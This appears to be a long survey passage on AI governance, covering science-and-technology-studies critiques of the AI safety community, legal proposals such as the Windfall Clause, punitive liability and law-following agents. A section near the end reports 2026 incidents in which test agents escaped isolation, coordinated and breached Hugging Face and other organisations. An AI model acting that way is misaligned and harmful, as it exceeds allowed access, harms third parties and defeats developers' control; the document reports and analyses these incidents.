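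India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group, during the summit, signing on February 20. The State Department had launched the group in December 2025 to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI, and India was not among the first members. Israel and Qatar joined within 48 hours of each other in January, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). Pax Silica's founding declaration deals with supply chains and economic security. It sets no safety standards for frontier models and does not oblige members to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, so of O'Keefe's three commitments, it comes close only to controlling the hardware.

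## The critique from science and technology studies

Lawyers and diplomats mostly asked whether a plan for governing AI would survive a court, a legislature or a negotiation. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS), and others who share their methods, start earlier, by asking how a group decided that one danger deserved a plan, what it accepted as evidence and whom it counted as an expert. Png, for example, asked who writes the world's AI frameworks. STS scholars also hold that nobody can assess a technology apart from the institutions that use it. Dafoe, who had left STS, knew this way of thinking and had rejected much of it.

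### Sheep, soil and experts

A well-known STS case concerns sheep farming in Cumbria, in north-west England. In 1986 rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the Cumbrian hills, and government scientists told farmers that a ban on selling their sheep would last about three weeks. The scientists assumed the caesium would behave as it does in clay soils, which lock it away, but on Cumbria's acid peat the grass kept taking it up. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. Brian Wynne, a sociologist who interviewed the farmers, found that officials had ignored what the farmers knew about their own land and animals. For example, farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned, but scientists still tested a remedy on sheep in fenced plots, and later abandoned the trial.

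Wynne argued that the scientists' estimate contained assumptions about soil, sheep and farming, and that nobody who could have corrected them was involved, not that radiation is a matter of opinion. An STS scholar would expect an estimate of AI risk to have the same problem. A model that passes every test in a laboratory may still do harm in a hospital where nurses have no time to check its answers, and the nurses are the people most likely to foresee this.

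### The Ahmed study

The most detailed study of the AI safety community in this tradition is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues who worked together at Princeton. It uses two concepts. An epistemic community is a network of experts who share values and ways of producing knowledge, and who seek to influence policy. The political scientist Peter Haas popularized this idea in 1992. An epistemic culture is the everyday practices by which a group produces its knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed this idea by comparing particle physicists with molecular biologists.

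Ahmed had met members of the community as a graduate student at Berkeley, where they were a close-knit group on the edge of academic events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving them large sums through his FTX Future Fund. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see how the money would affect a group already well placed to have influence. On *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she explained that the team started with the fund's grants to find out who worked on AI safety. They then analysed four kinds of activity that keep the community going.

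Online community-building includes web forums and career advice. Most recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, though some were philosophers. They read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. A typical student might join a campus group, read those books, take a job at an AI company and post research on a forum in the evenings. Some people told Ahmed they didn't agree with all the ideas but liked the community.

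Forecasting assigns probabilities to events that have never happened, and these numbers are easy to repeat and spread. Hendrix recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his 2023 Senate forums on AI, went round the room asking people for their "p(doom)", the community's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.

**Research papers** often begin as forum posts. Other members build on them quickly, without waiting for peer review, because they believe time is short.

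Prize competitions pay people to argue about the community's central questions. In the clearest example, the Future Fund published its own estimates, including a 15% chance that, if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose published analysis moved that figure down to 7% or up to 35%. Entrants could publish elsewhere, but the usual route was a post on one of three community forums. An outsider could win by disagreeing with the fund, but only by changing one of its estimates, so the competition excluded arguments that the question itself was badly posed.

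Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that these activities reinforce each other and bind several overlapping groups into one epistemic community. Its members work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas always have a way into public debate. Ahmed also complained to Hendrix that industries usually have to declare the research they fund, whereas she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism.

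The study describes the community well, but it doesn't support every conclusion critics have drawn from it. The team started from one funder's grants, so they were bound to find people whom that funder had connected. They did not measure influence or study a second community in the same depth, and economists or climate scientists might be just as close-knit. And Haas used the term "epistemic community" for groups he thought useful, including the atmospheric scientists behind the Montreal Protocol, who shared values and methods and were right about the ozone layer.

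There is also evidence that the community is less uniform and less closed than the term suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with safety experts, found them more divided than outsiders might infer. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to track which risks the community wrote about. It found that members shifted towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT appeared, and that most authors wrote about the whole range of risks instead of splitting into camps. When Open Philanthropy ran a successor to the Future Fund's competition, it received 135 entries and also gave $75,000 to the organisers of a forecasting tournament that had produced an awkward result. The tournament's median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while its median specialist in forecasting put it at 0.38%, and neither group changed its estimate much after months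 of argument.

The critics' own peer review is also open to question. The Ahmed study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, whose editors, Burrell and Metcalf, told Hendrix that contributors had reviewed each other's papers. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science publications. Earlier reviewers had told some contributors that their papers were too negative or generalised too much. Those comments could be either the censorship the editors describe or ordinary criticism.

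### From a forum post to a draft treaty

The idea of pausing AI development spread quickly. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who had led the founders' survey of AI researchers, posted an essay called "Let's think about slowing down AI" on the forum LessWrong. She argued that people worried about AI had dismissed the option too quickly, and pointed out that societies had held back other technologies, such as human cloning. She also discussed many possible ways to slow AI and many doubts about doing so.

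Three months later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter warned of "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (quoted in Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). In May the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. By then activists had founded PauseAI, which proposed one of the draft treaties with a computing threshold.

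This sequence does not prove that Grace's essay caused the letter, since the Future of Life Institute had been organising conferences on AI risk since 2015 and GPT-4 alarmed many people who had never read LessWrong. The idea also changed between the essay, which offered many options, and the letter, which demanded only a six-month pause, without giving a reason for that length. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who publicly objected once the letter was already in the news. They wanted rules about what companies were already doing to workers and the public, and thought talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from this.

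The proposal failed. *The AI Safety Community Exists but Its Impact Is Uncertain*, published by Tech Policy Press, observes that the letter got headlines but did nothing to slow AI's momentum. The community could get an idea to a head of government within a year, which few academics manage, but getting a law passed takes much more than that.

### Who defines the danger

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar criticism from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). Both had worked at institutes for existential risk, and Kemp had already written with Cihon and Maas about whether to centralise AI governance. They called the field's dominant framework the "techno-utopian approach". They argued that few people in the world share its moral outlook, and that its adherents neglected what other disciplines had learned about assessing risk. They also worried that people convinced that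 everything is at stake will accept dangerous countermeasures.

Cremer and Kemp's most useful point concerns the definition of existential risk. The founders included any permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so a world of ten billion contented people who never develop advanced technology could qualify as an existential catastrophe. Most legislators who hear "existential risk" think it means extinction. Cremer and Kemp proposed studying how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of what it should become, so that someone who wants to prevent extinction doesn't have to accept a particular vision of the future. They also wanted to democratise the field's policy recommendations. When they published the paper, they wrote that they had lost friends and collaborators over it, and that colleagues had worried about losing funding.

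Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement before becoming one of its harshest critics, goes much further. Torres and Gebru group seven ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies we would almost certainly not be talking about artificial general intelligence, because they inspired the founders of DeepMind and shaped OpenAI and Anthropic. It is ironic that some of those who warned about the technology also helped to start the companies building it. But the acronym groups together people who want opposite policies. Bareis and colleagues make the same mistake when they credit the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm paid for the campaign against SB 1047, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking.

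Other critics accept the word "safety" but dispute who gets to define it. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, published an editorial in *Science*, "AI safety on whose terms?" They noted that AI companies were said to be investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people and organisations around it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from the simple view that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI is safety research, so a study of racial bias in hiring software belongs to the field as much as a study of deceptive models does. They argue that this view is in tension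 with how safety researchers and organisations talk.

The definition affects what researchers look at. Bareis and colleagues searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Almost none discussed what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, investment, data centres, companies and politics. Most treated AI as an agent whose abilities keep growing. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad pointed to physical limits on shrinking transistors and to falling research productivity.

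That result counts against the papers in the sample, but the sample leaves out most of the AI governance literature, which appears as institute reports and preprints. Belfield counted the gigawatts a training run would need and the companies in the chip supply chain. Anderljung and colleagues discussed theft, leaks and regulators who come to serve the industry. So by 2023 governance researchers had moved towards the STS position on hardware, but they had moved much less on the people who work with AI or live with its results.

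### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Critics of the safety community often belong to a neighbouring one, usually called AI ethics, which studies bias, surveillance, labour and other present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) measures how separate the two communities are. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classed 2,874 as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed, and mapped which researchers had written papers together.

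The main measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join two members of the same group. It was 83.1% among authors with at least two papers. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors was 68.2%. These percentages imply that for every 100 links between two safety authors, there are about 77 between two ethics authors and 36 between the groups, so 177 of 213 links stay inside a group. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to subject, about half of the links would have stayed inside a group, so the separation is real and fairly large.

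The divide between safety and ethics research is also easy to exaggerate. The picture above leaves no room for authors who work on both, yet Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed. The calculation seems to have left these people out or assigned each of them to a side. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a small elite connects the fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the labels at random, so nearly all of that concentration comes from the shape of the network. Better evidence of distance is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

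The study covers machine-learning and language conferences and three specialist ones, so its findings apply more to computer scientists than to people who write on treaties or statutes. Co-authorship also doesn't show whose work people read or whom they argue with. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) rejects the two-camp picture altogether, and the large group of mixed authors gives that view some support.

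### Which experts are missing?

In May 2024 the research institute Data & Society published a policy brief by Serena Oduro and Tamara Kneese, *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*. They argued that governments cannot govern AI through technical assessment alone, because a system's failures depend on who runs it, where and under what pressures. They therefore recommended that governments bring people from the humanities and social sciences into AI governance.

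A month later, a group of mostly technical researchers asked for almost the reverse. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, compared American, European and Chinese rules with what engineers could do at the time, and found that the rules often depended on tools that did not exist. Biden's executive order required companies to report large training runs, but nobody had a way to verify whether one was taking place. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test for systemic risks, but nobody had written tests for many of them. Chinese rules require companies to stop their algorithms from spreading negative information, which no known technique can guarantee.

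Reuel and colleagues do not compare the supply of technical experts with that of social scientists, though people sometimes cite this paper as showing that technical experts are scarcer. They reject the idea that technology alone can fix AI's harms, and ask for legal, political and social knowledge as well. Their best example involves both technical and non-technical problems. American aviation officials wrongly classed the software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as low-risk because their engineers lacked the technical skill to understand it fully. But Reuel and colleagues also mention limited resources and pressure from industry, and a government could hire excellent engineers without changing either.

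The kind of expertise needed seems to depend on the job. An agency that checks a developer's test results needs people who can run the tests, and few of them choose to work for government pay. A committee deciding which harms to test for needs nurses, recruiters, benefit claimants and people who study them. Mittelsteadt complained that Washington had filled this second kind of body with technologists. The founders' circle was better placed to supply technical experts, and its funders' lack of political experience did not help correct the imbalance.

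Expertise also has to reach policymakers. *Troubling Translation* (2025) examined two cases of sociotechnical researchers working on policy and found that relationships mattered more than translating findings into plainer language. Green-Lowe had made a similar point about congressional staff, and Dafoe had also valued networks highly. STS scholars who want to influence AI policy therefore face the same problem of reaching policymakers that they might have warned the founders about, and they have less money than the founders had.

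The critics also have to propose something a regulator can write into a rule. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers often complain that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a system. Metcalf, one of the special issue's editors, told Hendrix that his own paper on involving the public in the design of very large models described the tensions but offered no solution. But Burrell pointed to an existing rule in European data protection law, which lets people contest some automated decisions and have a human review them.

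Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit for bias and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so outsiders could not tell whether a company without a published audit was breaking the law or exempt. This finding, which came from studying how companies behaved under the law, is useful to anyone drafting a frontier AI statute.

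### Does it matter who worried first?

Many defenders of the founders think the whole critique misses the point, because a claim about extinction is true or false whoever makes it, and because the worry is much older than effective altruism. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people as they grew more capable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

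Both points are right, but the community's make-up still matters. When direct evidence is thin, people rely on expert judgement, and the value of combining many judgements depends on how independent they are. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. A hundred forecasters are therefore only as reliable as about two independent ones if the correlation is 0.5, and about nine if it is 0.1. People who have read the same books, posted on the same forums and applied to the same funders will probably share many errors, so a survey of them deserves less weight than its size suggests. The same applies to a survey of a department full of sceptics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers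 escaped academia's bad habits and perhaps lost some of its strengths. Their funding has since become more varied. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a forum post that assembles data on the field, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

The critics' other main argument is that speculative worries distract officials. Ahmed told Hendrix that when officials listen to people with such worries, they lose time for problems whose proposed solutions can be tested. The evidence for this is weak. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make them less concerned about present harms. The experiments don't settle the matter, because they measured the public's concern and officials' time is scarcer. But the EU addressed both kinds of problem in one Act, which puts duties on hiring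 software and on the most powerful models.

The description of AI's gravest risks as "speculative" has held up less well. In 2024 Ahmed doubted that AI added much to the danger of biological weapons, since instructions had long been on the internet. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 suggests that this is no longer safe to assume for well-resourced attackers, although the company was judging its own product. Loss of control, once a subject of thought experiments, now also appears in incident reports. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about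 700 had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

Anyone who dismissed AI systems acting outside their developers' control as science fiction in 2024 was wrong. The incidents are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. METR thought the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking power over humanity. A critic can still reasonably say that the inference from a breached company to human extinction rests on argument rather than observation.

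The details of these incidents also suit an STS explanation. Staff had configured the tests badly, the isolation failed, and OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar pattern behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, where engineers had gradually come to treat damage to the rocket's seals as normal because earlier flights had survived it. She could show this because a presidential commission had opened NASA's records. An investigator would need the same kind of access to an AI company's emails, meetings and staff to find out whether people there had come to accept small escapes before a large one.

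## How legal scholars entered the field

American courts let a plaintiff demand relevant documents before trial, so one way to get a company's emails is to sue it. Few people in the early AI governance community knew how to use tools like this. But legal scholars outside the community were already writing about AI, some of them years before Dafoe drafted his programme.

### Lawyers who were writing already

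In a 2004 book about catastrophes, the federal judge Richard Posner considered robots that turn on their creators. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that the US government should support research on safe AI instead of trying to prohibit advanced AI. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in private practice, wrote the most detailed early plan, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He began by asking what each branch of government does well. Legislatures have democratic legitimacy but little expertise. Agencies can hire specialists and act before anyone gets hurt. Courts are good at establishing what happened in a particular accident, but they act slowly and depend on expert witnesses chosen by the two sides.

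Under his proposed statute, Congress would state the aims of AI regulation and create an agency to certify systems as safe after seeing their complete source code and test results. Developers could still sell uncertified systems, but they would face strict liability, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had taken all reasonable care. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence.

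Liability for uncertified systems would also be "joint and several", so a victim could collect full damages from any company in the supply chain. If an uncertified system caused $10 million of harm, and the only company with any money left had supplied 5% of the code, that company would have to pay all $10 million and then try to recover the rest from the others. Every supplier would therefore have a reason to press for certification.

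Scherer said which institution would make the rules and what would happen to a company that ignored them. Seven years later, Anderljung and colleagues left the choice of agency open. Scherer was less reliable on the technology. He thought AI development would be hard to regulate because anyone with a modern computer could take part from a garage or a dorm room. That describes people who modify open models fairly well, but companies train frontier models in data centres that are hard to hide.

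Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, had hosted the first White House workshop on AI policy. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Calo (2017) set out the questions facing governments, including biased decisions, the use of force, safety testing, privacy and lost jobs. He preferred the word "policy" to "ethics" because a company can abandon an ethical code without penalty, and he worried that governments lacked the expertise to check what companies told them.

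Calo devoted the last part of the essay to rejecting Bostrom's argument about existential risk. He thought it unlikely that a machine could be primitive enough to pursue one arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, yet clever enough to defeat all of humanity. Bostrom's supporters would answer that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and doesn't make a goal sensible. Calo accepted that even a remote chance of extinction deserves some attention. His main objection was that too much attention would take time and money from work on harms already happening.

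The two groups knew of each other. Scherer cited *Superintelligence* and thanked Luke Muehlhauser and Daniel Dewey for comments on his drafts. Calo thanked Miles Brundage and cited a workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute on malicious uses of AI. The groups seem to have stayed apart mainly because they disagreed about which problems came first. They also published differently. Law professors build careers on long articles in law reviews, while the Oxford group wrote reports and memos for a small circle. Law professors outside that circle couldn't cite memos they had never seen. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* estimates that it covers at best about 70% of the work on many questions, because so much of the field's important work is unpublished.

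Lawyers themselves complained that their profession was slow to take up AI regulation. In 2016 Scherer found a "dearth of legal scholarship" on how to regulate AI. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) said that computer scientists and technologists dominated the debate on regulating AI as a technology, and that legal scholars had offered little to it. Scholars who write for law reviews have an incentive to say this, since they need to show that their topic is new, and by 2017 one article had already proposed a version of the Food and Drug Administration for algorithms. But the complaint fits the governance field well enough, because Dafoe had not listed legal scholars among the experts he wanted.

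### From a student group to an institute

The effective altruism movement eventually trained its own lawyers. An effective altruism group at Harvard Law School came up with the idea for the Legal Priorities Project in autumn 2018. Ben Delo, who had made his money from a cryptocurrency exchange, provided two rounds of funding, and the project launched in 2020. Its founders wanted to work out which problems legal scholars should study to do the most good, much as philosophers and economists in the movement ranked causes.

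The project published its research agenda in January 2021. Its ten authors included Christoph Winter, a founder of the project, and Cullen O'Keefe, who later wrote *Chips for Peace*. They argued that legal researchers neglect the question of which causes matter most. They proposed work on AI, synthetic biology, the design of institutions, and the methods and priorities of research itself, and left space law and animal law for later. The founders' first announcement had also listed extreme climate change, and a fellow later wrote a chapter on it. The project has since narrowed its work to AI and renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI.

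The Legal Priorities Project's first summer research fellowship drew 72 applicants for six places in 2020, and in 2021 the fellowship drew 148 for fifteen. For its one-week summer institute in 2022, the project received 473 applications, 42% of them from people at the world's top twenty law schools, and chose 35 participants from eighteen countries. Of the institute's applicants, 402 (85%) had very little or no previous exposure to longtermism.

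These figures show that many law students would consider the subject if someone offered them an introduction to it, but not how many were ready to work on it. Almost half the applicants were undergraduates, though in many countries law is an undergraduate degree. The programme also covered climate change and biological risks, so some applicants may have had no interest in AI. A week's course also requires much less commitment than a career.

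The institute existed to introduce people to longtermism, but only 14 of its 35 participants (40%) were new to it. The other 21 came from the 71 applicants who already knew about it. Applicants with previous exposure had about a 30% chance of getting a place, compared with about 3.5% for those without. Selectors may have had good reasons for this, since people who know a subject tend to write better applications about it.

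Several fellows stayed in the field. Matthijs Maas, who had studied the centralisation of AI governance with Cihon and Kemp, joined the staff after the 2021 fellowship. Cecil Abungu became a research affiliate after the 2020 fellowship. By 2024 the institute's lawyers were doing the legal analysis that earlier proposals had needed. They were examining which existing statutes could support rules on frontier AI and how the end of *Chevron* would affect them.

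### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe had already applied a lawyer's skills to the founders' idea that everyone should share the benefits of superintelligence. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a contract in which an AI company would promise to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous. Dafoe, Flynn and Garfinkel were among the co-authors, and OpenAI was among the funders.

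The amount depends on the company's annual pre-tax profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets.

| Part of the company's profits, as a share of gross world product | Share of that part it donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If the world produces $100 trillion a year, a company that earns $3 trillion would donate nothing from its first $100 billion, 1% of the next $900 billion ($9 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2 trillion ($400 billion). That comes to $409 billion, or about 14% of its profits. A company that earned $20 trillion would donate about $6.8 trillion, or 34%. The Saudi oil company Aramco earned about $300 billion before tax in 2022, one of the largest annual profits in history, and would have owed only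 about $2 billion.

Company directors owe a duty to the corporation, so shareholders might sue a board that promised to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. American law allows corporate charity, but courts ask whether a gift is reasonable. In a leading 1969 case, a Delaware court approved a gift worth about half a million dollars, partly because it fell within the limit that tax law then set for deductible donations. A gift of 14% or 34% of profits would far exceed that limit.

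O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the board made it. If the chance of earning $3 trillion is one in a thousand, the expected donation is $409 million, and the company gets goodwill from employees, customers and governments in return. This is a good legal defence for a company with a remote chance of success, but it weakens as the windfall becomes more likely. At a chance of one in twenty, the expected donation is $20 billion, which is much harder for the board to justify. A shorter paper with the same title, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), therefore recommends that companies sign before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits.

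The promise also has to bind the company. Under American contract law, a promise to make a gift is often unenforceable because the other side gives nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the company sign a contract with the body that distributes the money, so that someone could sue if the company didn't pay. The contract would also have to prevent the company from moving its AI business to a subsidiary that hadn't signed. Details like this are a large part of the drafting that Green-Lowe found missing.

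Economists would also worry that donations could discourage investment. If a project earns 20% before tax, a company that donates half the profit and pays 25% tax on the full profit keeps only 5%, so it may prefer not to invest. If it can deduct the whole donation from its taxable income, it keeps 7.5%. However, only a company already earning a tenth of world output would have to donate at that rate.

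*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* is more optimistic about whether companies would join. In its model of competing developers, companies gain from joining in a wide range of cases, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to leave after learning what their rivals can do. Sharing the winnings lowers enmity, in the terms of the 2013 race model, because it makes losing less bad. But no leading AI company is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest with its 2019 structure, which capped investors' returns and left anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent. In its October 2025 reorganisation, it dropped the caps and gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26% instead.

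### Making a near miss expensive

Ordinary liability law gives companies little financial reason to worry about the largest risks they create, because a company that kills millions of people can't pay for the harm and may no longer exist to be sued. In 2024, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller accident that the company can pay for. The added damages would reflect the risk of a catastrophe that the company ran at the same time.

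Suppose a company releases a model with a one in 100,000 chance of killing ten million people. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use, the deaths would be a loss of $100 trillion, and the expected loss is $1 billion. The model also has a 2% chance of causing a smaller accident that costs $100 million, an expected loss of $2 million. Under ordinary liability the company considers only the $2 million. It would not spend $20 million on a precaution that halved both risks, because the precaution would save it only $1 million.

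Weil would add punitive damages to the smaller case. If the court sets them at $1 billion divided by 2%, or $50 billion, the company's expected bill rises to about $1 billion, the same as the expected harm to everyone. The precaution now saves the company $501 million, so the company pays for it. This works because the precaution reduces both risks. A company could instead spend its money on avoiding small accidents without reducing the larger danger. Weil therefore wants the heaviest damages when the steps that would have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

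He would also allow punitive damages in AI cases even without the malicious or reckless conduct that American courts usually require. He would impose strict liability for training and releasing dangerous AI systems, as courts already do for blasting with explosives. Developers would have to carry insurance, since a company with $5 billion can't pay a $50 billion judgment.

The Constitution is a serious obstacle to Weil's plan. The award in the example is 500 times the actual harm, and in 1996 the Supreme Court struck down an award with that ratio in a case about a repainted BMW. In 2003 it said that few awards of ten times the harm or more would be constitutional, and in 2007 it held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case. Supporters can point to a 1993 decision in which the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme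 could have done much more damage. A legislature could remove the malice requirement, but not a constitutional limit.

A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. AI experts and forecasters differed eightfold in the tournament on extinction risk, and an estimate eight times lower would reduce the $50 billion in the example to about $6 billion. Scherer had warned that a party with enough money can always find a qualified expert to support its position, and a jury would find it very hard to choose between two such experts.

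Finally, Weil's plan can penalise a company only if a smaller accident happens before a catastrophic one. It could still make companies more careful from the start, because they would know that any accident might be ruinous. The plan would work best alongside a licensing regime, as an incentive to do more than the licence requires.

### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Liability law puts pressure on the people who build and use AI. In a 2025 law review article, O'Keefe, Winter, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Janna Tay proposed putting legal duties on AI agents themselves (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). They wanted developers to build agents that refuse to break the law even when the owner tells them to, because an agent that was merely loyal would be ready to commit fraud whenever its employer was unlikely to get caught.

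They were most concerned about government. A leader who wants to do something illegal has always needed people to carry it out, and some of those people refuse. If agents replaced soldiers, police officers and civil servants, that protection would disappear unless the agents could refuse too. The authors therefore wanted governments to use only law-following agents in these roles. They also wanted some developers or users to be required to show that an agent obeys the law before putting it to work. The agents would have duties but no rights, so they would not become legal persons as companies are.

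The proposal depends on deciding what the law forbids, and many laws depend on what someone intended. The American statute on computer crime, for example, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. When agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's staff had not told the agents to attack the company, and there is no settled rule on whether software can intend anything. O'Keefe and his co-authors would let the law treat an agent as having a state of mind for this purpose, perhaps by looking at its goals and plans, or judge it by how a reasonable person would have behaved. Either method would give an agent a duty it could break, though a court would still have to find a person or company to pay.

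The law is also often unclear. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to collect names and job titles from a public website. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that collecting public data this way probably did not violate the computer crime statute. The site's terms may still forbid it, and European data protection law may apply if some of the people listed live in Europe. An experienced lawyer would estimate the risk for the company, and an agent would need a rule for acting on such an estimate.

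Any rule for when an AI agent should refuse tasks that might be illegal will produce some mistakes. Suppose an agent has a thousand tasks, each with a 10% chance of being illegal. If it refuses only when the chance is above 20%, it does all of them and breaks the law about a hundred times. If it refuses whenever the chance is above 5%, it does none of them and turns down about nine hundred lawful requests. A sensible design would use a much lower threshold for violence than for parking violations, and would ask a human lawyer about hard cases. This is why the authors wanted agents to start with a core of important laws instead of every regulation in force.

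Some laws are unjust, and a perfectly obedient agent would enforce them more thoroughly than any human official. The plan to make agents obey the law protects people best in a country with independent courts and a constitution that limits the government. It would do little to restrain a dictator who can rewrite the law.

### The same networks

All three proposals begin with the founders' worries, such as extreme concentrations of wealth, mass death and machines that help a small group seize power. Lawyers made the answers more precise, but the questions mostly came from people in Oxford. The lawyers also moved in similar social circles. The Legal Priorities Project invited speakers from the Future of Humanity Institute, brought in career advisers from the effective altruist organisation 80,000 Hours, and held dinners at the movement's conferences. It also paid students at a Mexican university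 about $1,500 to run reading groups on longtermism and effective altruism. Anderljung, Belfield and Cihon commented on the project's agenda.

Lawyers from other backgrounds often question more basic assumptions. Margot Kaminski, a law professor, argues in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that regulating AI as a set of risks already involves a value judgement. She writes that risk regulation suits harms that are widespread or hard to trace to a cause, but that it also brings known problems from other fields. Proposals for how safe a system must be usually assume that someone should build it. A person harmed by an automated welfare decision may instead want compensation, or want the system shut down.

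The objection about networks is therefore largely right about priorities, but it goes too far if it means that the newcomers only repeated the founders' views. Abungu, one of the project's first fellows, went on to criticise the field for neglecting the Global South. Lawyers elsewhere also have networks and patrons. Calo, for example, disclosed that the interdisciplinary lab he helped to direct took money from Microsoft and two large foundations. A narrow outlook also does less damage to some kinds of legal work than to others. Longtermism has little bearing on whether a court would uphold a reporting rule, but a great deal on deciding which harms deserve a rule.

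### Training people to carry out the law

Most of the new lawyers went into research and policy. In 2026 some practitioners argued that the field was neglecting the people who make companies comply once a law exists, and they used European data protection law as a warning. The General Data Protection Regulation requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer who is independent and reports to senior management. In 2023 twenty-five regulators examined how this worked, using more than 17,000 responses. They found that some officers lacked the resources or knowledge they needed, some had conflicts of interest, and some did not report directly to senior management. Ireland's regulator, which oversees many of the largest American technology companies in Europe, imposed about €4 billion in fines over six years but had collected only about €20 million by January 2026. Companies can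 delay payment for years by appealing.

Many privacy staff now handle AI as well. In one survey by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, more than half of the respondents who were designing AI governance were building it on a privacy programme. Few of these staff have studied how advanced models fail. ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, has therefore been organising a seminar on frontier AI for practising lawyers and compliance officers in Europe.

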